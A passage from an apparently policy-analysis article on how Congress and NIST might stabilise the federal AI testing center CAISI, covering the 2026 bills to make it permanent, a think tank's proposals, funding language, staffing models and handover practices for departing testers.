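Both options require some confidence about future funding. Congress finished the spending bill for fiscal 2026 on January 15, three and a half months into the fiscal year and after a record-long government shutdown. A manager who does not know next year's budget will find it hard to hire a replacement six months before someone leaves.

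### Bills to make the center permanent

Congress has pursued a statute further than any other remedy. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced on June 18, has sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The committee also accepted amendments from two Democrats, according to the committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

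Obernolte's revised text of the bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST. This would be the office's fourth name, though its initials would again be CAISI. Roll Call reported that lawmakers also wanted to authorize funding. An authorization allows Congress to provide money later but does not itself provide any.

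The committee had approved a similar bill in 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, that bill was meant to secure American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 bill's stated purpose is almost identical, but it omits those words and refers only to evaluating AI systems. The change, which probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support, shows that politics shapes even a statute written to withstand it.

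At least three other proposals from 2026 have provisions on the center:

- The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill.
- Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), from April.
- The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again, as they did after 2024.

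### Protection from whom?

The America First Policy Institute also wants a statute. It called on Congress to guard the center's mission "against political turnover," and it proposed an annual budget of $50 million to $100 million. It was concerned that a future administration might use the center for diversity, equity and inclusion programs. It wanted the law to forbid such work explicitly, although it acknowledged that the center had never done any.

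A law like this could keep the center's technical work going under a Democratic president. It would do less to prevent disruptions like those of 2025 and 2026, which came from an administration the think tank supports. The brief also describes the center's role as carrying out "the Administration's AI priorities," a description that would not help a director resist White House pressure over a test result.

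The think tank also wanted the center to send senior national security officials and some congressional committees a quarterly report on international competition, with a classified annex. The report would be guaranteed to reach those readers, but not the public. A statute could go further and require the center to publish its evaluations by a deadline, with exceptions for secret or commercially sensitive details. One model is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which, as the Associated Press pointed out, shares its car crash test data with the public. Evaluations could still be suppressed under such a statute, but the public would be able to see that the center had missed a deadline.

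### Money, posts and handover

Congress could protect the center's funding by giving it "no less than" a certain amount, instead of "up to" that amount, in the statement for next year's spending law. NIST could not then easily spend the money elsewhere. Money that remained available for several years would help more with hiring, because NIST could fund a staff member's whole term.

A larger budget has support in both Congress and the White House. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, and that Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million a year. More money would not by itself make the center more independent, and might make it less so, because an office that depends on the White House for a large budget has more to lose by annoying it.

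The America First Policy Institute mostly proposes temporary staffing. It wants agencies to use IPA assignments more and the center to have preferential access to the US Tech Force, whose fellows serve at federal agencies for one or two years. It also proposes a reserve of technologists who would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. The reserve would start at the Pentagon. It would be a poor fit for a testing center if its members worked for the companies whose models they tested.

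The think tank evidently sees no conflict between a lasting mission and a rotating staff, and DARPA's record suggests that it is right. But the brief does not propose the permanent posts that would keep such a center stable. Permanent staff are best suited to jobs in which continuity matters more than recent experience at an AI company, such as maintaining the testing software, protecting companies' confidential information, and managing agreements with developers. A permanent deputy director would also help when the top job is vacant. However, federal pay limits apply to permanent posts too, and a few poor choices would be hard to undo.

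The easiest remedy is a written handover, which NIST can require without waiting for Congress. A departing tester could leave the code, a record of failed approaches, and notes on how each company provides access to its models. The center's published guidance already gives outsiders some of this information, but it cannot include confidential material. Notes are also a poor substitute for the trust a tester has built with a company's engineers, so a successor should ideally start a few months before the tester leaves and join the last tests. Under the hiring halt, however, a tester who leaves now may not be replaced.
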